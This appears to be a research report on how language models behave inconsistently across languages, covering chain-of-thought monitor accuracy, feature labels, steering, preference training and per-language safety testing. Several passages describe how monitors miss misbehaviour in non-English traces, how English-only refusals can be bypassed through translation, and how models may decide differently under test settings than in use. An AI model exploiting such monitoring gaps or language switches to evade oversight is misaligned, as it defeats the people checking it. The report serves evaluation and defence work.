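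A search found no study that reports a monitor's accuracy separately for each trace language. The closest is *The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues), which examined 16 models in 13 languages and concludes that monitoring is fragile when the language changes. The summary of its results gives an overall figure for how often traces were misleading, but not how often a monitor caught the same behaviour in each language.

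*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes a metric and a broad set of tests that could be adapted to compare languages. Researchers would need traces in several languages from tasks where they know whether the model misbehaved. One monitor could read each trace in the original and in translation, and native speakers could read a sample for comparison. The results should include false alarms as well as misses, because a monitor that flags every Swahili trace would catch all the misbehaviour in those traces without distinguishing it from acceptable behaviour.

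### Labels on internal features

A monitor could avoid relying on the trace's language by reading the model's hidden states instead. But thresholds set on English states can give wrong results in other languages, and the labels that describe features can be unreliable. A language model usually writes these labels from the texts that activate a feature most strongly. An auditor who sees the label "violent content" may assume the feature responds to violence in any language.

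Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this assumption with features from Gemma 3 27B. Serbian is useful here because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and software can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and selected features that were active on a sentence in English and on a Russian paraphrase of it. The miss rate is how often such a feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence:

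| Version of the sentence | Miss rate at layer 16 | Miss rate at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed to activate on Serbian text about four times as often as on an English paraphrase. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on three versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version, a gap that can't be seen from the label.

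The gap between English and Serbian is partly a result of the method, because Karne chose features that were active in English and Russian. Some features chosen for their response to Serbian would have missed it less often. Karne's selection doesn't explain the gap between Serbian's two alphabets. It may have favored Cyrillic, since the Russian text used to select the features was in Cyrillic, but the features still missed Cyrillic more often than Latin.

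When the feature with the relevant label doesn't activate, the model may still represent the meaning through a related feature. An auditor who watches only the labeled feature would miss this. Checking each label against translated examples before relying on it would reveal many of these failures.

### English traces or the user's language?

Developers could require every trace to be in English, which most open reasoning models already favour because of their training. The tools for reading traces are best tested in English, and a single team could review traces from all over the world. But a user who doesn't read English would have to trust a translation, and so would a local expert without English who might notice that the model had misunderstood the question.

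Requiring the model to reason in the user's language reverses these advantages, and its effect on accuracy varies. Zhao and colleagues tested two ways of getting models to reason in Bengali on general exam questions in that language. The models almost always ignored an instruction to do so, but they usually continued in Bengali when given a Bengali opening for the trace. With the opening instead of the instruction, accuracy fell from 56% to 34% in DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model but rose from 51% to 62% in a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama.

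The three conditions for useful monitoring can also pull in different directions. Here is an invented comparison in which each percentage applies to the cases that remain after the previous step:

| | English trace | Swahili trace |
|---|---|---|
| The trace contains evidence of the misbehaviour | 60% | 80% |
| The evidence survives any translation | 100% | 85% |
| The monitor recognises it | 90% | 75% |
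| Misbehaviour caught | 54% | 51% |

The Swahili trace contains more evidence, but the monitor catches slightly less. With a better translator or a monitor trained on Swahili, the result would reverse. Nobody has measured these percentages for real traces, so we don't know which language is safer in general.

Requiring a model to reason in English can also change the behaviour the monitor is meant to observe. In the nuclear game, Claude Sonnet launched far more often after an English prompt when it was also told to reason in English. If a developer added this instruction only during safety tests, they would be monitoring a model that decides differently from the one people use. The tests should therefore use the same reasoning language as the released model and set it in the same way.

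## Making a model behave consistently across languages

If a model gives different verdicts in English and Chinese, a developer has to decide whether the difference is a fault before trying to remove it. Some differences help users, and a method that removes every difference would remove those too.

### What should stay the same

| What varies | Example | Reasonable variation | What should stay the same |
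|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Feedback on a weak business plan | How gently the reply puts its criticism | Whether it mentions the main flaw |
| Local fact and custom | Naming a famous writer | Shakespeare in English, Cervantes in Spanish | The answer for a user who has stated a nationality |
| Contested values | A parent whose relatives want him to condemn his gay son | Disputed | Disputed |
| Safety limits | A request for help with a weapon that could kill thousands | The wording of the refusal | The refusal |

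The example about writers comes from Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*. They accept that a model should often adapt to the language of the question if it knows nothing else about the user. But the models they tested often adapted to the language even when the prompt stated the user's nationality, so a British user who asked in Spanish could get Cervantes. They count this as a failure to follow instructions.

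The case for consistency across languages is strongest for safety limits. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. But they favour firm rules where mistakes would have severe consequences, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. A refusal that works only in English encourages such manipulation, because anyone with a translation tool can get around it.

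Whether a model should give the same advice in every language is harder to decide when values are contested. One argument for uniform advice is that when a father asks about his son, the son's interests don't depend on the language the father types in. If the advice varied, a bilingual father could switch languages until the model agreed with him. Speakers of a language also disagree with each other, so a model that adopts their majority view may fail the people who most need to hear another one.

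The main argument for adapting is that users live with the consequences of advice where they are. Telling the whole family might be safe in one country and dangerous in another. A model can warn about that danger and still give the same answer about whether the son has done anything wrong, so part of the disagreement is about local facts. Experiments can't settle the rest, which is about values, such as how much weight adults should give their parents' wishes.

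Anthropic found that Claude is warmer in some languages and more rigorous in others, but says it isn't yet sure how much of this variation is desirable. Claude may be following each language's conversational norms, or its training may work less well in languages with less data. The constitution doesn't specify how Claude's values should vary by language, and Anthropic thinks deciding this would require weighing the views of each language's speakers.

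### Does Claude's constitution reflect one culture?

A model can treat all its users alike and still favour the values of one region. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 55 World Values Survey questions, chosen because countries disagree most on them, with national averages from up to 90 countries. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with the averages for Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th (0.77), and Pakistan and Libya came last (0.29 and 0.28).

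On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude fell outside the range of national averages. For example, it always rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability, while the averages ran from 1.12 to 9.02. Pourdavood describes such positions as held by no human population. That description makes Claude sound more unusual than it is, because a country averages 10 only if everyone in it answers 10. In the country that averaged 9.02, some people must have answered 10.

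Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for advice and added a sentence stating which of 12 countries the user was writing from. The country changed the position implied by the advice in only 25% of comparisons, and 60% of those changes were towards that country's average. Pourdavood ran each request once, so some of the changes are probably due to chance. Claude left the decision to the user's own culture or values in 3.5% of its replies.

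A universalist would see this as a strength, because people everywhere get advice based on equality and personal freedom. A pluralist would object that the advice may ignore the society in which the user has to follow it. Pourdavood presents both views and calls for people from more parts of the world to help write such constitutions.

The experiment can't show that the constitution caused the pattern, because it has no comparison model trained without one. Pourdavood accepts that the training data may contribute. Both models tested, Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, also predate the January 2026 constitution.

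The prompts varied the user's stated country but not the language. Resck and colleagues found that the language of a question can override a stated nationality. The two studies tested different models and questions, but if this finding holds generally, models give more weight to the language people use than to what they say about themselves, even though language is the weaker clue to nationality.

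### Steering political answers

One way to reduce political differences between languages is steering. Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, start with pairs of opposing statements based on the Political Compass Test and record the model's hidden states for them. They rotate each language's states to line up with the English ones, then average the differences between neutral and biased states to get one steering vector for all languages. The software applies this vector as the model writes, and applies it more strongly when the model is confident:

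strength = maximum strength × (1 − uncertainty)

Uncertainty is 0 when the model is sure of the next token and 1 when it considers every token equally likely. The researchers steered two models with 7 billion parameters and report the average stance on 62 statements in 32 languages. Scores run from −10 (left or libertarian) to +10 (right or authoritarian). These are five of them:

| Language | Before steering | After steering |
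|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | −2.49 | −0.78 |
| Persian | −2.17 | −0.68 |
| English | −1.10 | −0.37 |
| Thai | 1.36 | 0.46 |
| Zulu | 2.62 | 0.90 |

The gap between Portuguese and Zulu fell from 5.1 points to 1.7. But each score in the table shrank to about a third of its size, so the languages kept their order. A model that simply gave milder responses to every statement would show the same pattern, because the score depends on how strongly the model agrees or disagrees. The researchers' quality measure covers length, coherence and variety of vocabulary, so it probably wouldn't show whether the answers had become vaguer.

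Nadeem and colleagues also warn that using English as the reference may leave an English-centred bias in the other languages.

### Retraining the layers that set the output language

In *LinguaMap*, retraining about 5% of Qwen-3-32B's parameters made the model reply in the intended language almost every time. The researchers measured the language and accuracy of the replies, but not the model's opinions or moral judgments.

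A model can use the right language without making good decisions. After similar retraining, the older Bloom-7.1B always answered mathematics problems in the right language but solved only 3.6% of them.

The method could even make verdicts less consistent, because a retrained model would presumably write less of its reasoning in English, and the reasoning language can change a verdict. A developer should therefore test the model's judgments again after retraining.

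### Choosing a language for each question

Another option is to choose which language or languages to present each question in when the model runs. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (Mitra and Agrawal, 2026) tests models on multiple-choice questions in the original language, in English translation, or in both, and then tests two ways of switching between these modes.

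The first method, a fallback, starts with the original language. It asks again with both versions if the model is unsure, or if some of its earlier layers confidently favour another answer. The second has the model reason in the original language, reason again in English and then reconcile the two. Because this takes more computation, the researchers reserve it for groups of languages in which the model is often wrong, poorly calibrated and nevertheless certain. These are the accuracies for Urdu and Yoruba, the two languages with the least training text:

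| Method | Llama, reading | Qwen, reading | Llama, knowledge | Qwen, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original language only | 44.6% | 46.0% | 23.5% | 28.6% |
| English translation only | 44.3% | 85.4% | 29.4% | 35.9% |
| Both versions | 44.3% | 81.7% | 33.7% | 44.6% |
| Fallback | 55.2% | 71.1% | 28.6% | 38.0% |
| Reasoning in both | 69.7% | 83.6% | 34.1% | 51.4% |

The largest gain, 37.7 points for Qwen on reading questions, is relative to using only the original language. Using only an English translation did slightly better. The test questions also came with translations, which a working system would have to produce itself.

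A developer can choose the mode that answers the most exam questions correctly, but can't choose that way for the paternity dispute, which has no right answer. Sending every version of the dispute through English might make the verdicts consistent, but only because everyone would get the English verdict.

### Training on preferences in several languages

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Usually a person or another model chooses the preferred answer. Resck and colleagues instead used the model's own answers. They asked it everyday questions in eight languages, without mentioning a country, and took the option it chose in the most languages as the preferred one. They then trained the model to favour that option in all eight.

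They measured how often the languages agreed beyond what chance would produce:

agreement score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if a model gives the same answer in two languages on 70% of questions and would do so on 40% by chance, the score is 0.5. Training raised the score from 0.31 to 0.41 in a small Qwen model, from 0.41 to 0.48 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.58 to 0.66 in Gemma 2 27B. Telling the models the user's nationality, without this training, raised it by less than 0.04 on average.

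A model can be consistent across languages and still give a Mexican user the American answer every time, so Resck and colleagues also checked whether answers fit the stated nationality. For Llama, the share of answers that fit fell from 49.9% to 43.1%, and accuracy on questions about the eight countries in the training data fell from 69.8% to 62.0%. A variant with a less rigid vote recovered most of these losses. The other two models lost at most 2.5 points.

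Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, combine probabilities instead of counting votes. For a question in English and Swahili, the training target for each English answer is:

new English probability ∝ English probability × (Swahili probability)^β

The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1, and β sets how much the Swahili answer counts. Swahili has a matching formula with its own β. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the model prefers A in English but B in Swahili:

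| | Probability of A in English | Probability of A in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% |
| Equal weights (β = 1 for both) | 73% | 73% |
| English protected (β = 0.1 for English, 10 for Swahili) | 79% | Nearly 100% |

Even with equal weights, the combined answer is A in both languages because the model was more confident in A in English than in B in Swahili. Favoring the more confident answer helps on exam questions, since models tend to be less confident when they are wrong. On a question of values, greater confidence in one language may only mean that the model has seen more text in that language.

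The choice of weights had a large effect. When Liu and colleagues protected English, training changed 18.7% of the English answers and 54.2% of the Swahili ones. Accuracy rose by 4.2 points in Swahili and stayed about the same in English. With equal weights, English accuracy fell by 4.8 points. When they protected Swahili instead, English accuracy fell by 11.7 points, and training still changed more of the Swahili answers (44.8%) than the English ones (34.0%).

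Favouring English makes sense for exam questions, because the models are more accurate in it. If a developer used the same setting on the paternity dispute, training would mostly replace Chinese verdicts with English ones. The consistency score would improve, but the developer would have ranked equality above loyalty, perhaps without realising it. Liu and colleagues warn that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase legitimate differences between languages and cultures.

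### When an English fix carries over

Developers want to fix a problem in English and have the fix work in every language. This is more likely if the languages share the part of the model that the fix changes. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that refusals in languages with less training data partly use the same internal pathways as refusals in a language with plenty of it. Training aimed at these shared pathways reduced harmful replies more than the other methods tested. Political opinions shared across languages could likewise explain why training in English shifted political answers in other Western languages.

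The model that scores answers during training may not need multilingual preference data either. In *CroCo* (2026), preference training improved results in most languages even though the scoring model was trained only on English preferences. The scoring model only has to give the better of two Swahili answers a higher score, so its Swahili and English scores don't need to be on the same scale.

However, a fix can miss a language completely. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives these rates of unsafe replies from Qwen3-8B on one safety test, before and after a standard form of preference training:

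| Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 12.7% | 8.9% |
| Bengali | 22.2% | 15.6% |
| Javanese | 19.7% | 23.2% |
| Swahili | 94.9% | 94.9% |

The failure in Swahili isn't visible in the average over all the languages tested, which fell from 21.7% to 19.5%. Perhaps the model refuses so rarely in Swahili that training has little to strengthen, as seemed true of the refusal direction in Bashkir.

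Training on poor examples can also make a model less safe. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes training open models on refusals written by OpenAI's o1-mini. Training on the unfiltered refusals raised the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 percentage points, because some refusals were ambiguous.

Training data on one subject may only weakly affect a model's answers on another. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026), training on general cultural preferences moved factual answers in the intended direction in all nine comparisons, but less strongly than training on the factual questions did. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained to give the same answers across languages about capitals or school exams will also do so about family disputes.

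### Testing each language

These tests should include mismatched conditions because they occur in ordinary use, such as when a company writes its instructions to the model in English but its customers write in Hindi or Arabic. In *LinguaMap*, before the retraining, Qwen answered general exam questions in the intended language 45% of the time when the instructions were in that language, but only 8% of the time when they were in English. A test entirely in one language would not show this drop.

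Testers also need a baseline for how often repeated runs in the same language disagree, measured before and after any fix. Suppose two English runs disagree on 10% of dilemmas, and an English and a Chinese run disagree on 18%. If training reduces these figures to 2% and 10%, the model has become less random, but the gap between the two figures is still 8 points.

A developer who requires the same level of safety in every language may still need different settings to check it, as with the threshold on the assistant direction. Confidence scores cause a similar problem. Mitra and Agrawal found that when Llama answered reading questions in their original language, its confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 9 points in high-resource languages and 14 points in medium-resource ones. A rule that sends answers below 80% confidence to a human reviewer would therefore catch different shares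 of the errors in the two groups.

One solution is to set the monitor's threshold in each language so that the same share of harmless requests triggers a false alarm, then compare how many harmful requests it misses. Native speakers should check the harmless examples, since a clumsy translation can make a harmless request look suspicious.

Some testing of this kind already happens. Anthropic says the evaluations in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, show differences between languages in what Claude knows and how it handles sensitive requests. It also suggests comparing a model's values before and after release. The international network of AI safety institutes has run joint multilingual tests, which can draw on native speakers in the participating countries to judge whether a reply is really a refusal.

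Such tests need many prompts. If a model gives no harmful replies to 300 independent prompts in a language, testers can be about 95% confident that the true rate of harmful replies to such prompts is below 1%. Testing twelve languages to that standard would take 3,600 prompts, and testing the 34 pairings of prompt and reasoning language from Li and colleagues' formula would take 10,200. Pooling the languages would require fewer prompts, but a model that failed only in Swahili could still pass.
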